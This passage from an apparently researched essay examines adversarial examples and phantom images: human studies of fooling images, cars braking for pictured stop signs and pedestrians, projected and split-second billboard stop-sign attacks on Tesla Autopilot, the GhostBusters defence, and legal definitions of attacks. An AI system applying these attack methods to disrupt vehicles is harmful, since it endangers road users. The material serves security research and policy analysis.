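Much of the agreement came from a few pictures. One pattern that the machine labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 pictures, people matched the machine no more often than they would have by guessing.

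Dujmović and colleagues then showed people ten of the fooling images, each with the classifier's label and three alternatives. When the alternatives were random, people chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time. Another group got alternatives that shared some visible feature with the image. For a bright orange curve that the classifier labelled "volcano", these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group chose the classifier's label 28.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

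The researchers chose those rival labels by eye because they looked plausible, so 28.5% is probably near the low end of what any set of labels would produce. Random labels are probably near the high end, since most of them are easy to rule out. The orange curve was enough for people to narrow down the list, but not to single out a volcano. The classifier, with more than 99% confidence, ranked "volcano" above all 999 other labels, including the three that people found just as good.

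The choice of picture mattered too. For each of ten classes, the researchers compared the fooling images that people found most and least like the class. People agreed with the classifier well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, though the classifier was equally confident about both. When the researchers made their own fooling images of static, people did no better than guessing on any of them.

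"Baseball" can therefore pass the human-agreement test when the alternative is "roof" and fail it when the alternative is something else with red lines on white. Even a pass would be hard to interpret, because someone who prefers "baseball" to "roof" has noticed the stitching but probably doesn't think that stitching makes something a baseball. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people who can recognize such features would use them in their own categories.

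### Changing people's answers

Altered photographs, unlike fooling images, have an original label to compare with people's answers. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs for about 65 milliseconds each, followed by a flickering pattern. For each photograph, people chose between two options, such as "cat" and "dog" or "spider" and "snake".

The researchers blurred the input to ten networks roughly as the eye does, then computed changes to photographs that fooled all ten at once. The changes were large enough to see, up to 32 brightness levels out of 256, but someone with unlimited time could generally still tell what the photograph showed. For comparison, they also turned each change upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept the amount of noise the same but removed nearly all of the effect on networks.

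People made more mistakes with the real changes than with the same changes turned upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of people in each group, and estimate the increase in mistakes at 4 to 9 percentage points. The attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on networks that were not used to compute the changes.

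Some of those extra mistakes may have come from damage to important parts of the picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time with the cats and dogs, the participants still made slightly more errors with the real changes, 13.5% compared with 8.9%. Another condition in the 2018 experiment is better evidence that the changes pushed people towards a particular answer. The researchers might show an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and offer only two answers, "cat" and "dog", both of them wrong. People chose the targeted animal more often than the other one, which damage alone wouldn't explain.

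For their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels. They showed people two copies of one photograph, altered in different ways, and asked a question such as which looked more like a cat. Often neither copy showed a cat, so someone might have to choose between two copies of a photograph of an omelette. Nearly 400 people took part in each of these three experiments.

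People favored the copy that the networks' answers predicted, choosing it about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than an even split. In one experiment, with changes of only 2 levels, people chose that copy 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to compute the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. With so many participants, the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the effect on the network.

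In that experiment, the researchers altered one copy towards one class and the other towards a second class. People's preference between the two copies depended on which class the researchers asked about. But when people classified a single altered picture, they made few errors, even with the largest changes. A change can therefore make an omelette look very slightly more like a cat while people still recognize it as an omelette.

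### Were people fooled, or did the picture change?

Much larger effects are possible. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks to compute changes to photographs. They showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to people who then chose among nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". With the largest changes in their main tests, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size computed with an ordinary network had hardly any effect.

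These changes were less than a quarter of the typical difference between two ImageNet photographs, by the usual measure of distance, and random noise of that size barely affects people's answers. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as an error if it differed from the original photograph's label. This is the "corrupted instance" standard, which does not account for changes in what the picture shows. If a dog photograph now looks like a bird, "bird" may be a good description of it.

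Elsayed and colleagues ask whether they had fooled people or changed the true class of the images. They answer that people with unlimited time still mostly see the original object, so the hurried answers were mistakes. Gaziv and colleagues found that viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, but even 800 milliseconds is brief. Their results show that a fairly small change to an image can control what people report, but they don't show how many of those reports were wrong.

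People's answers to altered pictures might still serve as the standard for correct answers if classifiers trained to resist attacks gave the same ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such classifiers agree with people, using 1,008 computer-generated pictures. They designed each picture so that two of these classifiers would label it differently, for example as "lion" and "race car", and then had 60 people choose between the two labels.

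People mostly agreed with one another, and each person's choice matched the majority answer of the others 85% to 87% of the time. The four classifiers used to design the pictures matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be about 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers involved matches any given answer. One classifier could still have matched people far more often than the others, but none did.

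The results for 17 other attack-resistant classifiers are more informative because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make the pictures. These classifiers' answers matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people's answers matched one another's 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to get different answers from similar classifiers, so the gap may be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

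### Which human answer belongs in the key

Goodfellow objected to treating human perception as the truth because people can be fooled too. Elsayed and colleagues dealt with this by judging hurried answers against those of people with more time. This works because both groups judge the same photograph, and there is good reason to trust the answers of those with more time.

The answer options need as much care as the viewing time. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), 246 people had to assign a digit from 0 to 9 to each of nearly 20,000 pictures, many of them designed to make the digit uncertain. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) had people choose between "duck" and "rabbit" for pictures designed to resemble both. Such answers show how people sort the pictures, but "duck" isn't a mistake even if most people choose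 "rabbit".

Reznik's participants agreed well once they had two labels to choose from, but they were agreeing only on which label fitted better. A generated picture somewhere between a lion and a race car may show neither. Unlike a photograph, a fooling image has no real subject to check the labels against, and participants didn't have the option of giving the most sensible human answer, "a pattern".

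In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reverses the usual attack by altering a photograph until it looks like coloured noise while making sure that the classifier keeps its original, correct label. The design of his experiment includes a "cannot tell" button, but so far he has tried the experiment on only five people, and most of his evidence comes from other networks standing in for human viewers. On small photographs, one of these networks still recognized 48.5% of the most heavily altered pictures, compared with about 15% when he added random noise of the same size, so the altered pictures retain more of the object than they appear to.

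Suppose a photograph of a ship is changed into noise in which nobody can see a ship, and the classifier still confidently answers "ship". That answer is correct if the task is to identify what the original photograph showed, which people can no longer do. But it is an error if the task is to say what anyone can see in the picture now, because the right answer is then "cannot tell".

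## Pictures of stop signs and pedestrians on real roads

Some cars have braked for pictures of stop signs, such as those on billboards, that a human driver would recognize and drive past. Unlike with the noise and fooling images, people and machines recognize the same thing in these pictures but respond to it differently. Some of the pictures are on the road by accident, and others are put there to stop a car, so they show what the intent test adds when the picture and the error stay the same.

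### A restaurant sign, a billboard and a bus

In April 2020, Tesla began giving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, a trial feature that stops the car at traffic lights and stop signs. The owner of a Model 3 then filmed the car slowing down for a Burger King sign. Burger King used the film in an advertisement, Business Insider reports in *Tesla's Autopilot confused a Burger King sign for a stop sign*.

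Several Tesla owners posted pictures, but none showed a car repeating the mistake, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs*. The public evidence is therefore mostly one owner's video, which reached most people through an advertisement. The mistake is still plausible, because Tesla warned in its release notes of trouble with things that merely look like stop signs, according to The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020).

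This was a plain misclassification, since a Burger King sign isn't a picture of a stop sign, and nobody had designed the sign to cause the error. The campaign complicates the intent test a little, because a driver who went to a restaurant that day to make the car brake would have picked the sign because Autopilot fails on it. Gilmer and colleagues call this a test set attack. The same sign would have caused the same error for someone driving there for lunch.

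In April 2021, Andy Weedman posted that his Tesla Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign. After a few drives, he noticed a billboard with a picture of one. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* describes his video, in which the car is on Autopilot and goes from 35 miles per hour to a full stop in the middle of the road.

A billboard reminding drivers to stop for school buses showed a police officer next to a stop sign, and a Tesla on Autopilot took the picture for an actual stop sign. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* points out that the officer would have been about twenty feet tall at that scale. Jalopnik was impressed that the car recognized the sign on an unlit billboard, and objected only that it treated the sign as real.

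A similar story about pictures of people is harder to verify. In early 2026, several outlets reported that a driverless car in London had made an emergency stop because of a bus with a life-size advertisement for the 2015 film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* The car's software had apparently mistaken the pictured actors for pedestrians in the road.

The story comes from John McDermid, a professor of software engineering at the University of York who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles. He told it at the Science Media Centre, which holds briefings for journalists, and the *Daily Telegraph* reported it. The Science Media Centre's *Driverless taxis coming to London* lists him as a speaker at a briefing on the day Waymo, the American robotaxi company, announced a pilot service in London. Its summary of the briefing doesn't mention the bus.

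The timing probably explains how Waymo got into the story. Guessing Headlights ran the headline *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad*, but the article later acknowledges that McDermid named neither Waymo nor a date. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which credits the *Telegraph*, names no company. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, working from the *Express*, describes Waymo's plans alongside the incident but doesn't say the car was Waymo's.

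Waymo said it had been driving in London only since late 2025, according to The National's *Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads?* (2026). The film had come out ten years earlier, and buses don't usually carry ads for films that old. The car was more likely someone else's test vehicle, perhaps with much older software, so the story is weak evidence about the robotaxis of 2026.

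The mistake is believable. Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) explains that driving systems sort the world into a few categories and treat every human-shaped blob in the video as a pedestrian.

### The delivery robot in Tallinn

At about six in the evening on Monday, 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing at Luise and Tehnika streets in central Tallinn while the light was red. A bus driver braked sharply to avoid it, and standing passengers fell. The bus still hit the robot and pushed it along the road. The city's transport company told the Estonian public broadcaster that up to nine passengers were hurt, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*.

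The robot was making deliveries for Bolt, and Starship Technologies had built it. Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, offered several explanations, which El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* lists:

- It was dark, and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system.
- From where the robot stood, the signals for pedestrians and for vehicles lined up.
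- The robot's light sensor did not work properly.
- No vehicles were approaching the robot, which may have influenced its decision to cross.

With so many possible causes, it isn't clear how much the billboard mattered, and a manufacturer has an interest in pointing to causes outside its product. The last explanation is also odd, because a bus was close enough to hit the robot. Aaviksoo said that Starship's robots had crossed at this junction more than 4,000 times without trouble, according to a news-agency report in Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026), so they can probably read the signal there usually. It would help to know how many of those crossings were after dark with the billboard lit.

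The Teslas stopped for signs that did not apply to them, whereas the robot in Tallinn failed to stop for a light that did. If the signals lined up, the robot may also have read a vehicle signal as its own. Aaviksoo's explanation leaves this open, but it would be an interesting mistake, because the robot would have correctly recognized a real light that applied to somebody else.

### A man in a stop-sign T-shirt

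In 2024, Jason Carr, who makes videos about electric bikes in Arizona, tried to stop cars by standing near the edge of a road in a T-shirt with a convincing stop sign on it. Waymo's robotaxis came to a complete stop, and drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Some viewers objected that the cars had stopped because there was a pedestrian in the road. The motoring journalist Jordan Mulach reports that Carr then repeated the test from the footpath, and that three out of four cars stopped.

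Four cars are a small sample. A car drove on when Carr hid the sign, although he was still there, and this is better evidence. But he had to move to hide it, and a pedestrian who turns away or steps back also looks less likely to cross. A proper control would have him stand in the same place in a plain shirt while someone counts the cars that stop.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a person at the roadside isn't enough to make a Waymo stop. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, describes how the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos that didn't yield when he tried to use a marked crossing. If the cars often passed a man who had stepped onto a crossing, it would be surprising for three out of four to stop for a man on the footpath. But Fowler was on different streets, in San Francisco, so his recordings make the pedestrian explanation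 less likely without ruling it out.

Another explanation, which Carscoops attributes to Carr, is that the cars may have taken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. Waymo says in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo car froze briefly during trip near Downtown Phoenix* that it prepares its cars for such workers. If the cars did mistake Carr for one, both the shirt and the person mattered. This error would be more understandable than braking for a billboard, because drivers have to obey some stop signs that people carry.

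The OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses AI to sort its entries, lists both the Burger King sign (*Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*) and the shirt (*Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*). It classifies both as "hazards", regardless of Carr's intent, because neither event caused harm but similar ones could.

### Phantoms

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues had already stopped cars with pictures under more controlled conditions. They use "phantom" to mean a flat image, such as a projection or a picture on a screen, used to make an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) respond as if the pictured object were real.

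In one experiment, researchers closed a road and projected a picture of a pedestrian onto it. A Tesla Model X approached at 18 miles per hour with its cruise control on. Its dashboard showed a pedestrian, and the car braked to 14 miles per hour by itself.

In another experiment, they put a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road to stand in for a digital billboard. It played a McDonald's advertisement that they had edited to show a stop sign in the upper left corner for half a second. A Model X on Autopilot stopped in the road. They also got Autopilot to stop for a sign that appeared in an advertisement for only 125 milliseconds.

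The researchers showed the stop sign only briefly so that people would be unlikely to notice it. To find out how short the display could be, they made 24 videos for a projector that shows 24 frames per second. In the first, the sign appeared for one frame at a time, or about 41 milliseconds. In the second it appeared for two frames, and so on up to a full second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds.

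Weedman's billboard and the doctored McDonald's advertisement each contained a stop sign that caused a Tesla on Autopilot to stop. Under the intent test, the first case is an ordinary error and the second an attack, but nothing suggests that the car failed differently in the two cases.

An attacker could make the two even more alike. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attacker who breaks into a printing house's computer network and hides a road sign in an advertisement before it goes to print. The staff and drivers don't notice, and the attacker never has to go near the road. Someone could also pay for another billboard like the one about school buses. A photograph of it wouldn't help tell the attack from the accident, as with the identical detour signs that a road crew and a thief put up.

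Intent does affect what happens next. The school-bus billboard stays where it is, so an engineer can solve that problem by teaching the car to ignore it. An attacker whose picture stops working can try another, and can wait for a moment when a sudden stop does the most damage. Knowing that somebody meant to stop the car therefore helps engineers predict the next error and choose a defence, but it doesn't explain why the car stopped.

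Researchers have kept finding such pictures. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports that attacks using anamorphic art, which is distorted so that it looks right only from a particular viewpoint, succeeded over 90% of the time. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) includes an attack that projects false lane lines onto a track. The paper contrasts this attack with tiny pixel changes because false lines exploit a driving model's "intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". A model that steers by lane lines is supposed to follow lines that look like these.

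### In view and in force

The cases look different when one asks, for each, whether the thing is in view and whether the vehicle has to respond to it.

| Case | Is there a stop sign, person or red light in view? | Must the vehicle stop for it? | Did someone mean to affect the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger King sign | No | No | No |
| School-bus billboard | A picture of a stop sign | No | No |
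| Film advertisement on a bus | A picture of people | No | No |
| T-shirt | A picture of a stop sign | No | Yes |
| Stop sign in a television advertisement | A picture of a stop sign | No | Yes |
| Pedestrian projected on the road | A picture of a person | No | Yes |
| Crossing in Tallinn | A red light | Yes | No |

In five of the seven rows, "there is a stop sign" or "there is a person" is true if a picture of the thing counts. The same defense applied to the answer of the classifier that named the wrong object on a crowded desk. The recognizer may have been trained to find whatever looks like a stop sign, in which case its answer was correct.

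In *Autopilot Whopper*, Publicis, the agency behind the Burger King campaign, blames a "software bug". Nassi and colleagues say that phantoms are "definitely not bugs", because they don't come from a coding mistake that a line of code could fix. In their view, the detectors match shapes, outlines and colours, and nobody trained them to tell real objects from fake ones. Their example is a standard pedestrian detector that marked people in advertisements as real pedestrians, much as the car in McDermid's story did.

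The training is underspecified, as it was for the horse detector. If every stop sign in the training pictures is a real one beside a road, "looks like a stop sign" and "is a stop sign that drivers must obey" fit the pictures equally well.

But the car as a whole has to determine whether it must stop here, and detecting a stop sign isn't enough to settle that. A stop sign governs a lane only if someone with authority put it there for the traffic in that lane. On Weedman's road, the recognizer's report was defensible, but the decision to stop was wrong. The error came after recognition and before that decision, when the system treated a picture of a stop sign as a sign in force.

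Standing is harder to judge for signs than for people. Whether a person is in the road is a physical question that other sensors can help answer. A projected pedestrian has no body for radar to detect, and the actors pictured on the bus were flat. But a real stop sign is also a flat picture, painted on metal. Its authority comes from where it stands and who put it there, which its surface doesn't show.

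Extra sensors don't help if the car doesn't act on their readings. The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors and braked for the projection anyway. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car responds to what the camera detects even when its other sensors detect nothing.

### A second check

The same researchers proposed a check called GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. It works on road signs after the ordinary recognizer has found one:

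1. Cut the sign and its surroundings out of the video frame.
2. Give four small neural networks one kind of evidence each. The first gets the surroundings with the sign masked out and judges whether a sign belongs there. The second looks at the surface, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection. The third gets the brightness, because projections give off more light than real signs. The fourth gets the apparent motion between frames, which indicates depth.
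3. Let a fifth network combine their findings and decide whether the sign is real.

The researchers trained the check on video of real signs, which they recorded while driving through a city at night, and of phantoms that they projected onto nine surfaces. With the threshold set so that it made no false alarms in their test, the check caught 99.4% of the phantoms. A single network that did the whole job caught 97.6%. The check reduced the success rate of phantoms against seven sign detectors from about 90% to under 1% on average. It takes only about a thousandth of a second per sign.

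These are very good results for projections at night. A printed billboard in daylight is a different problem, because it doesn't glow and has no bricks showing through. Detecting it would depend mostly on the network that checks the surroundings, which might work well, since few real stop signs hang in the middle of a billboard. But that network learned from places where fixed signs do and don't stand, so it might reject a construction worker's stop sign in the middle of the road. A car that ignored the sign could hit the worker.

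Jalopnik raised a similar problem in 2021. A car that has learned to ignore stop signs on billboards may also ignore a real one in front of a billboard.

GhostBusters checks whether a sign is real, which is slightly different from whether the car should obey it. A metal stop sign on the back of a lorry, on its way to a building site, is real but doesn't apply to any driver. The check would have to reject that sign because of its surroundings, yet accept the one that swings out from the side of a school bus. Jalopnik's suggestion of putting a code on official signs that cars could verify would address a sign's authority more directly. The code would have to be tied to a place, because otherwise a sign that a thief had moved would still pass.

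### Is it safer to stop?

DM News takes a more relaxed view of the London bus, saying that the car detected a possible danger and stopped, which was better than the alternative. Waymo has defended some of its own stops in a similar way. After a dozen of its cars stood still together on a street in Phoenix, the company said that stopping is sometimes the safest choice given the information a car has, according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Waymo says software glitch caused a driverless traffic jam in Phoenix*.

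A little arithmetic supports this. Let p be the probability that the figures ahead are real people, H the harm of hitting them, and S the harm of a needless stop. Braking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × S

If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should brake whenever p, the probability that a real person is ahead, is above about 0.1%. It should stop even if there is a 99% chance that the figures ahead are only an advertisement, because the remaining 1% is above that threshold. Braking can therefore be the right decision even when the figures turn out to be printed on paper.

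This justifies the braking but not the recognition. A system that reports pedestrians with near certainty when there is only an advertisement has made a mistake that happens to lead to a cautious action. The high confidence matters in practice because it removes the reason to slow down and check again from closer up, which the car could do if the system reported uncertainty.

The argument also depends on S being small, and McDermid doubts that it is, because an unexpected emergency stop can surprise the drivers behind. In the Tallinn accident, the passengers got hurt because their driver braked hard for something that really was in the road. A needless stop at the same speed would presumably have thrown them just as hard.

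A stopped car can also be dangerous. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance crew on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer quickly moved the car, and the emergency service said the delay did not significantly affect patients, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). Axios also reports that Waymo's cars had come under scrutiny for illegally passing school buses in Austin. Making a car more willing to stop reduces errors like these school bus violations, but it also makes the car stop for more billboards unless it gets better at telling real objects from pictures of them.

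Caution is harder to justify for a stop sign than for a person. Missing a real stop sign can be fatal, so it is reasonable enough for a car to stop the first time it meets an unfamiliar billboard showing one. But Weedman's car braked at the same billboard repeatedly, in traffic that had no reason to expect it. Each stop carried the same risk and made the car no less likely to stop there again.

Caution also makes the car easier to attack. If the car brakes whenever it estimates a 0.1% chance of a real person, an attacker only needs a picture good enough to produce that estimate. The rule that a written sign may make a robot more cautious but never less has the same weakness. Carr's robotaxis did nothing dangerous, but they stayed stopped in the road until he walked away or hid the shirt.

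## How law and security standards separate errors from attacks

Lawmakers and security engineers have had to define how an error differs from an attack, because the two can carry different duties and penalties. Most of their definitions rely on intent, but the wording varies enough that the same image can count as an error under one definition and an attack under another.

### Two paragraphs of Article 15

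The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 15 of the Act covers errors in paragraph 4 and attacks in paragraph 5.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to "errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system or the environment", particularly when they interact with people or other systems. Makers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include a backup or fail-safe plan.

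Paragraph 5 requires AI systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change what a system is used for, what it outputs or how well it works. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack, including "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That last phrase is almost word for word OpenAI's broad 2017 definition of an adversarial example. It doesn't limit the size of the change or mention what people would see in the picture.

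Text in a photograph of a skin lesion could fall under either paragraph. A nurse's note beside the lesion that happens to mislead the classifier is part of the environment, so paragraph 4 applies. If a patient writes "malignant" there to support a false insurance claim, paragraph 5 probably applies.

Paragraph 5 is less clear about someone who searches ordinary photographs for one that gets past a filter. That person hasn't designed an input, so the listed example doesn't quite fit. But the maker's general duty to make the system resilient against people who exploit its vulnerabilities still seems to apply. The term "third parties" also seems to leave out an owner who tricks their own machine.

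Makers of high-risk systems originally had to comply by August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the kind of system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed this. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review explains.
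- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, makers can generally keep selling a type of system that was already on the market, as long as they don't significantly change its design.

A maker has to satisfy both paragraphs, so reclassifying a fault doesn't remove the duty to deal with it. But the amendment makes the classification matter more. A system that meets certain conditions under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, now counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This presumably covers paragraph 5 but not paragraph 4, so the maker would still have to show resilience to errors under the AI Act itself.

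Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the AI Act leaves such requirements for motor vehicles and some other products to each industry's own rules. The amendment did the same for machinery, which probably includes many robots. The European Commission has to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

### Definitions from NIST and Microsoft

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a voluntary guide to attacks on AI. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. It therefore uses the intent test to decide what to cover.

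Other tests reappear in the descriptions of individual attacks. Vassilev and colleagues write that adversarial examples often need only a minimal change, and that people still recognize the original class in the altered image. But they also include visible attacks, such as printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs, so a small change is typical but not necessary.

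Their glossary defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a model misclassify or misbehave in use. The definition doesn't mention an adversary, so taken by itself it would cover a stop sign dented by hail if a classifier misread it. It would leave out an unaltered photograph that somebody picked because a classifier fails on it.

The glossary's entry for "integrity violation" is more relevant to the apple labelled "iPod". An integrity violation occurs when someone forces a system to perform badly against its "intended objectives" and to produce what the attacker wants. Because this definition depends on the system's purpose rather than the wording of the question it received, a note that exploits badly chosen captions would still count as an attack.

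*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint project of Microsoft and Harvard, lists errors and attacks together. It calls a failure intentional if an active adversary causes it while trying to subvert the system for her own goals. In an unintentional failure, the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This basic division is older than modern image recognizers. A 1994 list of computer risks, described in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), already separated inadvertent mistakes from wilful misuse.

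The phrase "formally correct" relies on the stated-question test. The phrase fits a car that brakes for a billboard, because the billboard does have a picture of a stop sign on it. It doesn't fit some other failures that Kumar and colleagues list, such as classifiers that do worse in fog or on noisy pictures, because those answers are wrong.

Microsoft's list also classes "natural adversarial examples", inputs that somebody found by searching for ones the system gets wrong, as unintentional failures. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) does the same, and adds badly specified objectives as another area of failure. But a person who runs such a search to get a banned picture past a filter is an active adversary with a goal, so the failure is intentional by Microsoft's definition. Microsoft's list seems to sort these cases by whether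 anyone altered the input, not by whether anyone meant to cause the failure.

| Text | How it identifies an attack | Other tests it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Intent | None |
| NIST's guide | Intent | Small change and human agreement, for typical cases |
| Microsoft's list | Intent, with an exception for unaltered inputs | Stated question, to define unintentional failures |

None of the three involves asking the recognizer a new question. This makes sense for a general rule, since many recognizers can't take one, but it means an attack still counts as an attack even if a better question would have defeated it.

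Microsoft changed its development process to use the list. Its engineers must identify threats to a machine-learning system before releasing it, and its security staff have a standard way to classify reported weaknesses. A failure that nobody recognizes as an attack may therefore go to a different team or to no team at all.

Kumar and colleagues also asked whether each kind of attack breaks the usual rules about who may access a computer. They found that seven of the eleven, including altered images and misleading physical objects, do not, because the attacker submits a picture just as any other user would. These attacks are hard to fit under laws against hacking, which mostly assume that somebody has broken in.

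### Is a doctored sign a hack?

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, a study by lawyers and computer scientists, applied it to five invented cases:

- A violent man hides a sound command in a television advertisement, and his former partner's digital assistant publishes her location.
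- The founder of a driverless-car company alters stop signs near a competitor's plant so that its cars read them as speed limits. Someone is hurt in a collision.
- A shoplifter wears makeup that makes a face-recognition camera take her for somebody else, although people still recognize her.
- Teenagers rate thousands of skateboarding pictures as "risk averse" to mislead a credit-scoring system, and one of them gets a loan and defaults.
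- An employee reconstructs patients' private data by questioning a model that recommends drug doses.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access without authorization. It also punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Courts have applied the term "protected computer" to nearly anything with a chip, including mobile phones.

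A prosecutor could argue that the altered stop sign transmits information to the car. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court accepted that a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system was a transmission. Calo and colleagues find that courts read the law more broadly when public safety is at stake. If the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software, the CFAA would almost certainly apply.

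The defence could answer that the founder got past no security measure and broke no terms of service, and that the car's camera viewed signs as intended. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found a sequence of buttons that made an electronic poker machine declare him the winner. The court declined to treat this as hacking because he hadn't bypassed any protection. Calo and colleagues think it a stretch to call a small change in a street scene a transmission like those in ordinary hacking cases, and they conclude that the law is unclear.

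The prosecutor's case is even weaker when the car responds to a misleading picture, such as a stop sign on a man's T-shirt. The founder tampered with an official sign, but this man changed only his own clothes, and if nobody is harmed, it is hard to say what damage he did to the car.

### The trouble with either reading

If altering a sign counts as hacking because it feeds false information to a camera, wearing makeup to avoid face recognition may count too. The law doesn't always require physical or financial harm when the computer belongs to the government and serves security. A traveller who wears such makeup at an airport could then be committing a federal crime, though Calo and colleagues expect most people to see the makeup as a reasonable way to protect privacy.

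The intent test doesn't distinguish the founder from the traveller, because both mean to fool a machine. They differ in what they want from the error and in whether they had a right to make the change. A criminal law needs to cover both differences, though a test for attacks may not need to cover either.

The CFAA also punishes attempts. Calo and colleagues ask whether someone who alters a stop sign has attempted to attack every passing car, including those with human drivers.

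A broad reading would also threaten research. The researchers who projected an image of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla used the methods an attacker would, and they intended the car to make a mistake. The CFAA has no exception for people who test systems to make them safer, although US copyright law has one for encryption research. Companies can also sue under the CFAA, and some might do so to avoid embarrassment.

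Two later changes ease these worries somewhat. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law's ban on exceeding authorized access, which no longer covers misusing information one is allowed to obtain. In 2022, the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the Court's decision didn't address the provision on transmissions that cause damage, which is the most relevant to a doctored sign, and the department's policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

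A narrow reading, under which tricking a recognizer isn't hacking, causes a different problem because it may give companies less reason to make recognizers that are hard to trick. The CFAA doesn't make anyone liable for selling a vulnerable product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, does bring complaints against companies with poor security, but it has generally thought of security in terms of break-ins.

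Calo and colleagues suggest that the FTC could treat weak resistance to known tricks as an unfair business practice without deciding whether the person who plays the trick is a hacker. That seems the better approach, because the maker's duty to fix a car and the punishment of whoever tricked it don't both have to depend on whether the trick counts as hacking.

### What an injured person has to prove

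Britain has made a similar separation for accidents. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by a London law firm, sets out four conditions under which the insurer must pay under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018:

1. The vehicle caused the accident while driving itself.
2. The accident happened on a road or in a public place in Great Britain.
3. The vehicle was insured.
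4. Somebody suffered damage, which includes injury.

None of these depends on why the car went wrong, so if a car brakes for a picture and someone is hurt, the claim is the same whether or not the picture was there by accident. The Act also covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, so the insurer can't avoid liability just by blaming a prankster. It can pay the injured person and then try to recover the money from the prankster, so classing the event as an error or an attack may still affect who pays in the end.

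This route may not be open to people hurt by the robotaxis that began carrying passengers in London in September 2026. A vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody has to control or monitor it, and these cars have safety drivers. Anthony Gold thinks their presence would probably rule out the automatic claim in most cases. An injured person might then have to show that the safety driver was negligent or the software defective. The picture's origin could then matter a good deal, because a defendant could argue that someone else's deliberate trick caused the accident.

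### A stop sign on an awning

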